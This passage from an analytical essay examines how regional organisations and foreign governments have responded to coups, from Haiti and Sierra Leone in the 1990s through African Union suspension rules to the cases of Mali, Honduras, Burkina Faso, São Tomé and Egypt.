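Nigeria, which already had troops in Sierra Leone, tried force first. Its navy shelled Freetown, the capital, on 2 June, but the attack failed and the junta's men captured a number of Nigerian soldiers. ECOWAS then turned to negotiation, sanctions and military pressure. In August it adopted an embargo, which Garfield lists among the decade's fairly comprehensive ones. On 8 October the Security Council's Resolution 1132 added a worldwide ban on selling the junta oil and arms, and a travel ban on its members. The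 resolution allowed ECOWAS to enforce the embargo but did not authorise an assault on the capital.

Two weeks later the junta signed a peace plan in Conakry, Guinea. Under the plan, Kabbah would return by 22 April 1998, the coup-makers would receive immunity, and the fighters would disarm. As at Governors Island, a junta under a new oil embargo agreed to restore the president on a date several months off, then found reasons to delay. Koroma's side objected to the role of Nigerian troops and demanded the release of the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, whom Nigeria was holding.

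In February 1998, after clashes around their base at the airport, the Nigerian-led West African troops attacked and took Freetown in about a week. Kabbah returned on 10 March. The Security Council, which had not approved the operation beforehand, welcomed the end of the junta. Nigeria's ruler, General Sani Abacha, had himself seized power in 1993, and the Commonwealth had suspended his country. West African governments sent troops or threatened to in several later crises, including The Gambia's.

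Sierra Leoneans contributed a good deal to this result. Many civil servants and teachers refused to work for the junta, and local militias known as Kamajors fought it in the countryside, so Koroma never fully controlled the administration or the territory. The embargo made his position worse by reducing his fuel and revenue. It is hard to say how much the embargo weakened his soldiers, because they were also fighting a war.

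The war continued after the restoration. The junta's troops had escaped from Freetown with many of their weapons and fought on beside the RUF. On 6 January 1999 they broke back into the capital, where thousands of people died before the West African force drove the attackers out. That July, Kabbah signed an agreement at Lomé that pardoned the rebels and gave Sankoh a post with the rank of vice president. The war ended only in 2002, after a large UN force and British troops intervened.

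Haiti differed from Sierra Leone because the Americans controlled what happened to the defeated army. They disarmed its heavy weapons unit, which had taken part in the coup, and Aristide dissolved the army in 1995. In Sierra Leone, the intervening force recaptured the seat of government but left a rival army in the field.

### Guatemala and Paraguay: power grabs undone within days

Two other Latin American power grabs, a self-coup in Guatemala and an attempted coup in Paraguay, collapsed without an embargo or an invasion.

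On 25 May 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court and suspended parts of the constitution. The Constitutional Court ruled against him the same day. Newspapers defied his censors, and business leaders, unions and civic groups opposed him. The OAS met under Resolution 1080 and its secretary general led a mission to the country, while the United States suspended aid and threatened Guatemala's trade privileges. The army accepted Serrano's actions at first, but on 1 June its commanders told him he had to leave office. When his vice president tried to succeed him, the Constitutional Court blocked the move, and Congress chose Ramiro de León Carpio, the human rights ombudsman, as president.

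The trade threat gave exporters an urgent reason to want Serrano out, and the officers could see that backing him would bring economic losses. But the judges had acted before any foreign penalty took effect, and their ruling gave the army a legal way to change sides.

In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and purged the courts. As in Guatemala, the OAS invoked the resolution and the United States suspended aid. Fujimori had the support of the army and most of the public, and he stayed in power after conceding elections for a new constituent assembly. Since the foreign response was similar in both countries, the outcomes probably differed mainly because of who obeyed each president at home. Guatemala's dependence on the American market may explain some of the difference.

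Foreigners played a larger part in Paraguay. On 22 April 1996 President Juan Carlos Wasmosy ordered the army commander, General Lino Oviedo, to retire. Oviedo refused and demanded that Wasmosy resign. Wasmosy took shelter in the American embassy and nearly resigned. The American ambassador and other diplomats urged him to stay in office. The OAS secretary general flew in, and Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, Paraguay's partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, made clear that Paraguay would lose its place in the bloc if there were a coup. The navy and air force stayed loyal to Wasmosy.

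Wasmosy, whom foreign diplomats had helped to keep in office, then offered Oviedo the defence ministry if he would leave the army. Oviedo accepted and retired on 24 April. The deal infuriated crowds in the capital and members of Congress, and their opposition led Wasmosy to withdraw the offer the next day.

### Did force do all the work?

The timing in Haiti supports the view that the threat of force moved the generals more than sanctions did. They held out through 17 weeks of a near-total trade ban and gave way on the night the invasion aircraft took off. In Sierra Leone, the junta survived four months of UN sanctions and lost the capital in about a week of fighting. Schulz and Marcella, writing for the US Army War College before the invasion of Haiti, described the crisis as a zero-sum game between forces that might be fundamentally incompatible. If they were right, no economic pressure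 short of collapse would have produced a compromise, because the officers expected to lose their power and perhaps their lives if Aristide returned.

But force also failed twice. The shelling of Freetown in June 1997 did not dislodge the junta, and the USS Harlan County turned back from a hostile crowd. Resolution 940 by itself did not persuade Cédras to step down. The juntas gave in or lost to large forces that governments had clearly decided to use.

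Decisions to restore an ousted president depend on interests that most coups do not affect. The US Coast Guard intercepted 66,954 Haitians at sea during Aristide's exile, which made Haiti a domestic problem for Clinton. Nigeria already had soldiers in Sierra Leone before the coup.

Sanctions did help somewhat. Garfield notes that people credit them with keeping Haiti's junta from gaining legitimacy, and because other governments refused to accept either junta, each country still had a lawful president to restore. Years of failed embargo probably also made it easier to win votes for Resolution 940. However, governments could have achieved most of the effect on legitimacy through non-recognition and suspension, without a trade ban that impoverished the population. The strongest argument for going further is the June 1993 measures, which brought Cédras to New York within days. If the agreement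 had kept them in force until he left the army, they would have been a fairer test of what an oil embargo can do without an invasion.

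## 1999 to 2012: regional organisations write standing rules against coups

The governments that returned Aristide and Kabbah to office worked out most of their penalties after the coups. Between 1999 and 2012, regional organisations wrote down penalties in advance for all their members. The change was greatest in Africa. The Organisation of African Unity (OAU), which the African Union later replaced, had treated how a government came to power as that country's own business. Seven of the 15 West African leaders who signed the founding treaty of ECOWAS in 1975 were military rulers, as Odinkalu (2025) points out in *A ruler's shield?*.

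OAU leaders condemned the Sierra Leone coup at their 1997 summit, and in Algiers two years later they rejected unconstitutional changes of government in general. The continent's human rights commission supplied a legal argument for sanctions in a case about Burundi, which neighbouring states had blockaded after soldiers overthrew its government in the 1990s. A Burundian association complained to the commission, which upheld the blockade on the grounds that the coup had breached the peace of the region as well as of Burundi, and so concerned other governments too.

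### What the African texts require

In July 2000, at a summit in Lomé, Togo, the OAU (2000) agreed on a definition of an unconstitutional change of government. The Lomé Declaration lists four situations:

- a military coup against a democratically elected government;
- an intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government;
- its replacement by armed dissidents or rebels;
- an incumbent's refusal to give up power to the winning party after "free, fair and regular elections".

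A sub-committee had recommended a longer list, which by Odinkalu's account included failing to call an election at the end of a term, manipulating the constitution to prevent a democratic change of government, and proven election rigging. The heads of state left these out and resolved, in the OAU's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, "to restrict the definition" to the four situations.

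At the same summit they signed the OAU's *Constitutive Act* (2001), the treaty that founded the African Union and took effect the following May. Article 4 lists "condemnation and rejection of unconstitutional changes of governments" among the Union's principles, alongside non-interference. Article 30 bars governments that "shall come to power through unconstitutional means" from taking part in the Union's activities. Because of the future tense, the ban did not apply to leaders who had taken power by coup years earlier, such as Libya's Muammar Gaddafi.

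Article 30 does not specify who decides whether it applies or how a suspension can be lifted. Under the Act, the Union may intervene by force on its own decision only against war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, so after a bloodless coup it would need a request from the member state.

In December 2001, ECOWAS leaders used stronger language in their *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001), declaring "zero tolerance for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means". They also barred serving soldiers from running for office and ruled out substantial changes to electoral law in the six months before a vote unless most political actors consent. The sanctions article is much weaker. If democracy is "abruptly brought to an end by any means", ECOWAS "may" respond in three rising steps. It can refuse to back the state's candidates for international posts,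 then refuse to hold meetings there, and finally suspend the state from its decision-making bodies.

None of the measures on that list would deprive a junta of money. ECOWAS's power to send troops comes from an earlier agreement, the December 1999 protocol on conflict prevention and peacekeeping, which it can invoke when an elected government is overthrown.

The African Union's members first planned another declaration, according to *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance past, present and future*. The Commission, the Union's secretariat, argued that they had already adopted many declarations and persuaded ministers to authorise a binding treaty instead. That treaty, the *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* (2007), came into force on 15 February 2012. It binds only the states that have ratified it, whereas Article 30 of the Constitutive Act binds every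 member.

The African Union kept the four Lomé situations in Article 23 but dropped the word "military" from the first, so that a coup by civilians also counts. It added a fifth, any constitutional or legal amendment that is "an infringement on the principles of democratic change of government". This restored a version of constitutional manipulation, which the heads of state had removed from the list seven years earlier.

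### How a suspension runs

The African Union's 15-member Peace and Security Council makes the decision. It does not have to wait for a summit of all 55 African Union members, so it can act quickly. On 25 October 2021, Sudanese soldiers arrested the civilian leaders of a transitional government. The Council met the next day and suspended Sudan (Hellquist, *The Continental Voice*, Verfassungsblog, 2021). Sudanese voters had not elected that government, so the Council went beyond the Charter's wording, which refers to coups against a "democratically elected government".

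Under Article 25, the Council must suspend a state once it finds that an unconstitutional change has occurred "and that diplomatic initiatives have failed". The second condition allows the Council to delay. When Sudan's army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after mass protests, the Council gave the officers 15 days to hand power to civilians, and then another 60. It suspended Sudan in June, after security forces had killed more than a hundred protesters.

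A suspended state loses its seat but must still pay its dues and respect human rights. The Union often has more contact with the state after suspending it, because it sends mediators and fact-finders. People who had no part in the coup can also lose access to a court. In September 2021 the ECOWAS Court of Justice stopped hearing cases from suspended West African states, and it did not resume for nearly 14 months. Odinkalu calls this "odd at best", since ECOWAS's protocol commits it to supporting a suspended state's return to constitutional order.

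The Lomé Declaration gives coup-makers six months to restore constitutional order, and the state is suspended throughout. During this period, the secretary-general finds out what the coup-makers intend, asks African leaders to apply "discreet moral pressure", and brings in the regional bloc. If the coup-makers still refuse after six months, the organisation should add limited sanctions, such as visa bans, reduced contact between governments and trade restrictions, while taking care that ordinary citizens do not suffer disproportionately.

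The timetable helps mediators more than it helps a removed president. Under the Declaration, officers face little more than the loss of their country's seat at meetings for the first six months, including the first days, when they are most vulnerable. The 2007 Charter has no six-month wait and allows the Union's Assembly of heads of state to impose "punitive economic measures" at any point, but does not require it to do so.

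The Charter requires only that "the situation that led to the suspension is resolved" before a state is readmitted. Hellquist found that the Council usually lifted a suspension once the coup-makers had freed detained leaders and a civilian-led transitional authority was in place. Sudan returned on that basis in September 2019 with its generals still sharing power, and they carried out the next coup two years later.

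Article 25(4) is much stricter. The perpetrators "shall not be allowed to participate in elections held to restore the democratic order", and they may not hold any responsible post in the state's political institutions. Without this ban, an officer could seize power, hold an election and return to the Union as an elected president. But the junta runs the election, so the Union can enforce the ban only by refusing to readmit the country if a perpetrator wins. In January 2026 it readmitted Guinea under Doumbouya. Saeed and Weldemariam, in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*, blame the lack of a stable standard for when constitutional order has been restored. Amani Africa's *Coup d’état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies* argues that such leniency gives coup-makers back what they value most, recognition as legitimate leaders.

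The Charter also requires members to prosecute or extradite coup-makers and to give them no sanctuary. It provides for trials before a court of the Union, although the 2014 protocol that would make unconstitutional changes an international crime is not in force. These provisions make a coup riskier for those planning it, but they could also make one harder to end. Haiti's generals left in 1994 with the promise of an amnesty and a flight to Panama, and a junta that can expect neither has more reason to stay in power.

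### Rules in the Americas, the Commonwealth and the European Union

Other organisations had similar rules by the early 2000s. Unlike the others, the European Union's rule applies to countries that receive European aid. It comes from Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific states.

| Rule | Trigger | How automatic it is | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African Union, Charter of 2007 | A coup, a takeover by mercenaries or rebels, a refusal to leave after losing an election, or an undemocratic amendment | The Council must suspend once it finds that a change has occurred and diplomacy has failed. | Suspension; the Assembly may add economic measures. |
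| ECOWAS, protocol of 2001 | An abrupt end to democracy, or massive human rights violations | Heads of state may act. | Three steps, ending in suspension |
| OAS, Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001 | An interruption of the democratic order, or a change to the constitutional regime that seriously impairs it | Two thirds of member states must vote to suspend. | Suspension |
| Commonwealth, Millbrook programme of 1995 | A clear violation of its principles, especially the overthrow of an elected government | A group of foreign ministers judges each case. | Exclusion from ministerial meetings; after two years without progress, from all meetings and technical aid |
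| European Union, Article 96 (2000) | A breach of human rights, democratic principles or the rule of law | Consultations come first, except in urgent cases; European governments then decide. | "Appropriate measures", usually cuts to aid |

The African Union's rule comes closest to being automatic. Fifteen states can trigger it, and the word "shall" in the text makes doing so mandatory. In the Americas, suspending a state takes a two-thirds vote, so a little over a third of the members can block it. Lifting a suspension also takes two thirds, so a minority can keep a state out after most members want it back.

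The OAS wording leaves a gap for self-coups. Under Article 19, either an "interruption" of democracy or a damaging "alteration" of the constitutional regime is an obstacle to taking part in OAS meetings, but the suspension procedure in Article 21 mentions only an interruption. A president who dismantles the constitution piece by piece can expect an emergency meeting and diplomatic visits, but his lawyers can argue that the OAS has no power to suspend his country.

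Article 96 has the broadest trigger of the five rules and is the only one whose main penalty is financial. It also most resembles a negotiation, because the accused government meets the Europeans and offers commitments before they decide how much aid to withhold.

### How consistently the African Union has acted

The Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, reported in *Strengthening the AU's sanctions regime* (2022) that the Peace and Security Council had handled 22 cases since 2005 and suspended the state in 20 of them, or 91 per cent. Fosu and Nyinevi, in allAfrica's *Africa's Power Grabs Are Rising*, found the African Union strict in 17 of the 20 coups they recorded between 2001 and 2022, or 85 per cent. Researchers' totals differ. Hellquist counts the suspension of Sudan in October 2021 as the 22nd, while the ISS counts 20 uses of sanctions against 15 states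 between 2000 and 2022. Still, every count shows that the Union usually does what it promised. It suspended Egypt in 2013, for example, while the United States did not decide whether a coup had taken place.

The 91 per cent covers only the cases that the Council took up. Fosu and Nyinevi also recorded six presidents who manipulated constitutions, and they found that the Union did not respond directly to any of them. Adding those six to the 20 coups lowers the Union's rate to 17 in 26, or 65 per cent.

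*Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État* (Hosoi, 2025) examines all the coups since 2007 and concludes that the Union's decisions on sanctions are more systematic than critics allow. Hosoi argues that the Union enforces civilian control. It rarely imposed sanctions after what he calls "non-pure military coups", and it lifted sanctions only after a civilian-led transition or an election. If he is right, many of the apparent exceptions follow an unwritten rule that is narrower than the Charter, and plotters who learn that rule could try to avoid sanctions by installing a civilian figurehead.

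The Union has done far less beyond suspension. The Lomé Declaration provided for a five-member sub-committee to monitor sanctions, but the Peace and Security Council set up a sanctions committee only in 2009, and it had still never operated by 2022. ISS's *Spotlight* (2025) attributes this to a lack of support from member states. The ISS also notes that most settlements after coups have let some of the coup-makers into government, despite the ban in Article 25. A colonel weighing a coup therefore faces a penalty that is close to certain but small. Governments lobby hard against suspension, so he would clearly rather avoid it, but it would seldom outweigh gaining the presidency.

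### Zimbabwe in 2017 and Chad in 2021

In November 2017, soldiers in Zimbabwe took control of the capital, detained the 93-year-old president, Robert Mugabe, and pressed him to resign. Firstpost's *African Union says army's detention of Robert Mugabe 'seems like a coup'* (2017) reported that Alpha Condé, the president of Guinea and chairman of the African Union that year, said the takeover looked like a coup, and that the Union demanded an immediate return to constitutional order. Mugabe resigned on 21 November. The same day, Moussa Faki Mahamat, chairperson of the African Union Commission, welcomed the resignation as "an act of statesmanship" and recognised the people's wish for a peaceful transfer of power (African Union, 2017).

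The Union never suspended Zimbabwe. Africa Is Country's *When is a coup a coup?* (2018) quotes its peace and security commissioner, Smail Chergui, who said that the events were "not a coup according to African Union rules" because there had been no violence and Mugabe had "left in honor". Neither test is in the rules. Chergui could have argued more convincingly that a suspension would have had no obvious aim, since crowds in Harare had celebrated Mugabe's fall and few people wanted him back. The Conversation's *The crisis in Zimbabwe shows the inconsistency of African intergovernmental organisations* argues that the officers avoided the word "coup" because they feared suspension under Article 30. They left the presidency to Emmerson Mnangagwa, a civilian from the ruling party, which fits Hosoi's pattern well.

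Chad does not fit this well. President Idriss Déby died in April 2021 in fighting with rebels. Under the constitution, the president of the National Assembly should have taken over, but a military council installed Déby's son Mahamat, a general. This was about as clear a case of military rule as the Council had seen, yet it did not suspend Chad. Governments had adopted an automatic rule to avoid weighing suspension against other goals, but Hellquist notes that the Council's communiqué shows it openly weighing stability against the return to constitutional order.

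Defenders of the decision could point out that nobody in the capital had overthrown Déby. That argument is sound under the Charter's list, but Article 30 covers any government that comes to power unconstitutionally. They could also point out that armed rebels were still in the field. But the Union suspended Burkina Faso when officers seized power there nine months later, in January 2022, even though its army was also fighting insurgents. Mahamat Déby won a presidential election in May 2024.

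### Presidents who rewrite term limits

Condé had called the events in Zimbabwe a coup. In 2020 he held a referendum in Guinea that reset his term limit and caused widespread unrest. The African Union imposed no sanctions over the referendum, but it suspended Guinea within days after soldiers overthrew him in September 2021.

Critics conclude from this sequence that the rules protect whoever is in office. Odinkalu argues that African governments struck a bargain in the 1990s: leaders would face real elections and leave when their terms ended, and in return nobody would remove them by force. Most countries that revised their constitutions in those years added term limits. Governments then enforced only the part that protected them. Between 2002 and 2020, incumbents in 18 African states lifted or altered term limits 24 times, according to research by Siegle and Cook that Odinkalu cites. Regional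 rules offer little protection against such changes. The ISS notes that the ECOWAS protocol does not list these "constitutional coups" and that the Central African bloc has no democracy protocol.

Fosu and Nyinevi add that constitutional manipulation preceded the recent coups in Gabon, Guinea, Chad and Sudan, which would mean that tolerating such manipulation encourages coups. The link is plausible, but four cases are too few to establish it. Uganda abolished its presidential term limit in 2005 and Rwanda relaxed its own in 2015, and neither had a coup in the following decade.

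The rules do not serve only incumbents, because they also cover presidents who lose elections and refuse to leave. The African Union supported the effort to remove Laurent Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire and refused to recognise Yahya Jammeh in The Gambia. In both cases a named winner was waiting to take office, whereas a president who changes the constitution before the vote prevents anyone else from winning.

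Hellquist gives the most serious reason for keeping the rule narrow. The rule works because fifteen governments can agree within a day that soldiers have seized a broadcasting station. They would argue for months over whether an amendment that parliament passed and voters approved was undemocratic, and each dispute would make the rule on coups look more political too. Saeed and Weldemariam similarly warn that the boundary the rule depends on becomes unstable once lawful procedures can count as unconstitutional.

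Courts could take over some of these judgements, but they are slow. In 2015 Burundi's constitutional court allowed President Pierre Nkurunziza to seek a third term, and civil society groups challenged the decision before the East African Court of Justice. The regional court dismissed the case twice before its appeal chamber held, in November 2021, that the Burundian ruling had violated the East African Community's treaty. Nkurunziza had died in June 2020, shortly before the disputed term was due to end.

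A narrower test would answer much of Hellquist's objection. *Presidential term limits and the African Union* treats such manipulation as an "undemocratic change of the constitution" and proposes principles for amending constitutions, which the Union would monitor and enforce. One workable principle would be that no amendment may extend the tenure of the president in office when it passes. Governments could check that almost as easily as they can check for a coup. The Union could also penalise such leaders without suspending their states. Fosu and Nyinevi suggest denying them the Union's chairmanships and seats on the Peace and Security Council, which would at least keep them from judging coups elsewhere.

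A regional limit on presidential terms is difficult to adopt because presidents would have to vote for it. In 2015 West African leaders considered a two-term limit for the whole region but dropped the idea after The Gambia and Togo objected.

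## 2003 to 2015: juntas pressed into elections or handovers

By the early 2000s, the Commonwealth and regional organizations in Africa and the Americas had published rules under which a country could lose its seat after a coup. The results varied widely. Two coups collapsed within about a week, while Fiji's coup leader ruled for almost eight years and then won an election.

| Coup | Main outside measures | Time from coup to outcome | Outcome |
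| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiji, December 2006 | Suspension by the Commonwealth and the Pacific Islands Forum, travel bans, European aid cuts | 7 years 9 months | The coup leader wins an election. |
| São Tomé and Príncipe, July 2003 | Threats to aid, talk of Nigerian intervention, mediation | 7 days | Restoration |
| Honduras, June 2009 | OAS suspension, cuts to aid and loans, visa bans | 7 months | Handover after a scheduled election |
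| Mali, March 2012 | Suspension, closed borders, frozen central-bank funds | 21 days | Handover, with the junta still influential |
| Egypt, July 2013 | African Union suspension, partial aid pauses | 11 months | The coup leader wins an election. |
| Burkina Faso, September 2015 | African Union suspension, threatened sanctions, mediation | 7 days | Restoration |

### São Tomé: a president returns in exchange for an amnesty

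São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off Central Africa, had about 140,000 people and 400 soldiers in 2003. Roughly half of the soldiers took part when Major Fernando Pereira seized the capital on 16 July. Seibert (2003), in *Coup d’état in São Tomé e Príncipe*, traces the plot mainly to a tiny political party whose leaders had fought in apartheid South Africa's Buffalo Battalion and wanted compensation from the state. The leaders told Pereira they would fight the army if it did not join them. He expected his men to lose, so he agreed to join on the condition that there be no bloodshed.

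President Fradique de Menezes was at a conference in Nigeria, out of the plotters' reach. Nigeria had a strong interest in his return, because the two countries were about to license a shared offshore oil zone. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, telephoned one of the plotters, Arlécio Costa, on the first day and warned him that if he behaved irrationally, Nigeria could too. Obasanjo reportedly also discussed military intervention with the African Union's chairman, though Menezes said publicly that he did not want intervention. The World Bank announced that it would suspend assistance, a serious threat to a country that depended on foreign aid.

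The junta had planned a council to run the country, but apparently none of the local politicians it approached would join. By the third day it had agreed to mediation. Menezes flew home on 23 July with Obasanjo and the Nigerian presidential guard, and parliament passed an amnesty that evening. VOA's *Sao Tome Coup Leader, President Sign Accord* (2003) put the interval at exactly one week, which places the case on the seven-day threshold between failed and successful coups.

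The bargain required few concessions because most of what the soldiers wanted was compatible with the president's return. The government promised them boots, mattresses, medical care and repairs to the barracks, and gave the army's command access to information about oil. The junta, which faced a much better choice than Haiti's generals had, dropped its demands for a transitional government and early elections.

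Such a bargain may also encourage the next coup. Soldiers in São Tomé had already detained a president for a week in 1995 and released him after negotiations. The 2003 plotters wanted foreign monitors because the government had not kept the promises it made in 1995. By late September 2003 the army was complaining again. An analyst quoted in the Institute for Security Studies' *São Tomé and Príncipe’s hidden turbulence* suspected that political figures had recruited Costa for another attempt in November 2022.

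### Burkina Faso: the regular army takes the president's side

Pereira went free after his week in power, while General Gilbert Diendéré, who led the coup in Burkina Faso, went to prison.

A transitional government had run Burkina Faso since the 2014 uprising against President Blaise Compaoré. His presidential guard, the RSP, remained in place after he lost power and repeatedly disrupted the transition. On 14 September 2015 an official commission recommended disbanding the guard, according to Good Authority's *Here's how you bring down a strongman government without a civil war*. Two days later the guard took President Michel Kafando, his prime minister and two ministers hostage.

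The African Union's *Communique* (2015) of 18 September suspended the country and gave the coup-makers 96 hours to restore the government, much less than the six-month timetable in the Lomé Declaration. If they did not, travel bans and asset freezes would apply automatically, and the Union would list the guard's senior officers as terrorists and open talks on cutting the junta off from the regional central bank.

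ECOWAS sent the presidents of Senegal and Benin, who offered the guard terms closer to the São Tomé bargain. Their draft agreement had thirteen points, according to Africa Is Country's *Thirteen propositions* (2015). It would have freed the hostages, restored Kafando, given the coup-makers immunity, and let Compaoré's allies stand in the coming election despite a new electoral law that excluded them.

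People in Burkina Faso rejected the draft because they had a better option, which was to resist the coup. Trade unions called an open-ended strike, and young people barricaded roads in the capital's outer districts. In provincial towns, crowds went to the barracks and demanded that the army stop the coup. Many regular soldiers already resented the guard's better pay and equipment. Army units entered the capital on 21 September. Firstpost's *Burkina Faso coup leaders, army sign deal to end standoff* called this the 11,000-strong force's first public stance since the coup. The next day ECOWAS dropped its conditions and demanded that the transition resume.

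Late that night the guard agreed to stay in its barracks and the loyal troops agreed to pull back 50 kilometres, according to DW's *Burkina Faso reinstates interim President* (2015). Kafando resumed office on 23 September. On 26 September the Council lifted the suspension and put the other sanctions on hold, according to the African Union's *Communique* (2015).

The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) credits the nationwide protests with pushing the army to confront the guard. It relied heavily on interviews with people from the protest movements, who may have been inclined to emphasize their own role. Still, the order of events supports their view, since the army marched before ECOWAS hardened its position and before the African Union's deadline ran out. Outsiders contributed in smaller ways. According to USIP, the mediators' arrival reduced the guard's violence. Diendéré could also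 present his surrender as obedience to an ECOWAS decision.

### Mali: neighbours freeze the treasury

In Mali, junior officers under Captain Amadou Sanogo overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré on 22 March 2012, five weeks before an election in which he was not standing. On 29 March a delegation of West African leaders flew to the capital, Bamako, but could not land because of demonstrators at the airport. They went back to Abidjan, where ECOWAS (2012) gave the junta 72 hours to comply or face these measures:

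- closed borders with every ECOWAS state, except for humanitarian purposes, and no access to their seaports;
- a freeze on Mali's accounts at the regional central bank, the BCEAO, and on aid from two regional development banks;
- travel bans and asset freezes on the junta and its associates;
- the recall of ambassadors, and exclusion from regional sports and cultural events.

The sanctions article of the 2001 ECOWAS protocol provides for nothing harsher than suspension, so Sanogo could not have learned from it that Mali's neighbours would try to cut off his fuel and the money for his payroll.

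The freeze was possible because Mali shares a currency, the West African CFA franc, with seven other countries, and the BCEAO manages it from Dakar, in Senegal. Suppose a government collects 60 billion francs in a month and owes 80 billion in salaries and bills. If it controls its own central bank, it can have the bank create the missing 20 billion, though this would cause some inflation. A government in the currency union cannot do that. Once the BCEAO freezes its accounts, it may also be unable to spend whatever part of the 60 billion it has deposited there.

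The damage can spread to private business. ECOWAS had also threatened to cut Mali's commercial banks off from the BCEAO, according to Global Issues' *Regional Leaders Give Mali Junta Three Days to Step Down* (2012). Banks that cannot refinance lend less, and importers struggle to pay suppliers abroad. When the region restricted Mali's finances again in 2020, the head of a bank workers' union dismissed fears that the country would run out of cash but called the limits on international transfers a "big problem", according to Modern Ghana's *Mali's central bank stranded*.

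Governments can get around part of a freeze. In 2012 the BCEAO blocked most of the Malian government's spending, and the treasury rerouted key payments through commercial banks, according to the IMF's *Implementing an Effective TSA in Mali* (2014). ECOWAS soon lifted its sanctions, but by the end of the year the state's scarce money was spread across more than 3,400 bank accounts. In Côte d'Ivoire, Laurent Gbagbo responded to a similar cutoff in early 2011 by seizing the BCEAO's local branches. Most large banks closed, but he held out until his opponents' troops captured him that April.

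Financial sanctions enforced through the regional central bank also have a weak legal basis. In Modern Ghana's *Financial restrictions on Mali following coup will 'asphyxiate' the economy*, the economist Ndongo Samba Sylla asked why a supposedly independent central bank owned by eight states should enforce the decisions of a 15-state political bloc. Such sanctions may also make governments want to leave the shared currency, and the bloc would then lose this leverage.

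### Two weeks to an agreement

Sanogo promised on 1 April to restore the constitution, a day before the sanctions began. On 6 April he signed an agreement to hand power to civilians, and ECOWAS lifted all the sanctions two days later, according to the Mail & Guardian's *West African nations lift sanctions imposed on Mali* (2012).

The sanctions had been in force for only four days when Sanogo signed, too short a time to do much damage. Egypt Independent's *Mali loses control of north as sanctions imposed* reported that economists expected petrol stations to run dry within weeks, and that the junta would soon have struggled to pay the soldiers whose loyalty it needed. Sanogo probably gave way because of the damage he expected. If so, Mali is among the best evidence that a credible economic threat can move a junta without an invasion.

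The war in the north makes this less certain. The soldiers had justified the coup by complaining that Touré was mishandling a rebellion there. Within ten days of the coup, rebels took the region's three main towns, and they declared independence on the day of the agreement. ECOWAS was offering to help defend Mali's territory once constitutional order returned, so Sanogo had a military reason to settle as well as a financial one.

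Under the agreement, printed in PA-X's *Accord cadre de mise en œuvre de l’engagement solennel* (2012), Touré would resign, the speaker of parliament, Dioncounda Traoré, would become interim president and the officers would receive an amnesty. The signatories left the junta's role in the transition "to be defined". Traoré took the oath on 12 April, 21 days after the coup.

ECOWAS had by then given up its leverage, much as the UN had in Haiti in 1993. Mali counts as a handover, but for many months the civilians governed only as far as the army allowed. Sanogo stayed at his barracks outside Bamako and still commanded armed men. In May, demonstrators who supported the coup beat Traoré unconscious in his office. In December, soldiers loyal to Sanogo arrested the prime minister and forced him to resign. An elected president took office only in September 2013, after French troops had intervened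 against the insurgents in the north.

ECOWAS had spared Malians a long embargo, but the coup still hurt the economy. Donors suspended budget support and the country fell into recession, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2012 Article IV Consultation* (2013).

### Honduras: the penalty outlasts the president's term

Honduran soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya into exile on 28 June 2009, and Congress installed its speaker, Roberto Micheletti, in his place. The OAS suspended Honduras on 4 July without a dissenting vote, the first use of the suspension clause in its 2001 charter. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank paused loans. The United States cut some aid and cancelled Honduran officials' visas. Neighbouring countries stopped overland trade for only 48 hours, and exports to the United States continued.

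Micheletti could wait because Zelaya's term was due to end on 27 January 2010, the constitution barred Zelaya from another, and the main parties had already chosen candidates for an election in November. Each week of negotiation left Zelaya less time in office if he were restored. On 30 October the two sides signed an accord that left his return to a vote of Congress but set no deadline for the vote. Congress voted on 2 December, three days after the election, and rejected his return by a large majority.

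Porfirio Lobo, an opposition candidate, won the election and took office on the scheduled day. This counts as a handover because neither Micheletti nor a military officer held the presidency afterward. But it is weak evidence that sanctions worked, since Zelaya would have left office on the same day without the coup. The pressure may have discouraged Micheletti from postponing the vote, but there is little sign that he planned to.

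The OAS kept Honduras suspended for 23 months and readmitted it in June 2011, only after an agreement let Zelaya come home without facing arrest. By then it could no longer restore him to office. The governments imposing sanctions could have refused from the start to recognise any election held before he returned, as several Latin American governments did. The United States recognised the result, which left the new government little reason to reopen the question of reinstating him.

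### Egypt: Gulf money outweighs the suspension

Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July 2013, and the African Union suspended the country two days later. But the suspension cost the generals no money, and Morsi's opponents abroad were ready to give them a great deal of it.

Within about a week of the coup, Saudi Arabia promised Egypt $5 billion, Kuwait $4 billion and the United Arab Emirates $3 billion. The $12 billion total, made up of grants, central-bank deposits and fuel, was about nine times the $1.3 billion in military aid that the United States gave Egypt each year. That August, security forces killed more than 800 protesters in a single day. When Western governments then discussed cutting aid, Saudi Arabia's foreign minister said Arab states would make up the difference. Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who had led the coup as defence minister, put total Gulf support at more than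 $20 billion by May 2014.

The Gulf monarchies regarded Morsi's movement, the Muslim Brotherhood, as a threat to their own rule, so Egypt would have lost their money if it had reinstated him. Their support therefore reduced the cost of sanctions and also gave Egypt's new rulers a financial reason to keep him out of office, the opposite of the incentive sanctions are supposed to create.

Sisi left the army, won the presidential election in May 2014 with about 97 per cent of the vote, and took office on 8 June. The African Union readmitted Egypt nine days later. Egypt had not ratified the 2007 Charter, which bars coup-makers from standing for election, but the Union could have kept it out under Article 30 of the Union's founding act. The readmission gave later coup leaders a precedent, well before Guinea returned under Doumbouya in 2026.

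Gulf money probably did not decide whether Morsi returned. Huge crowds had demanded his removal, and the army, the police and much of the judiciary supported it. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this an "endgame coup", one in which the military takes over a state already buckling under protest or violence. Without the Gulf states, Sisi would have faced a fuel and currency crisis that might have forced concessions to his opponents, but he would still have commanded the army.

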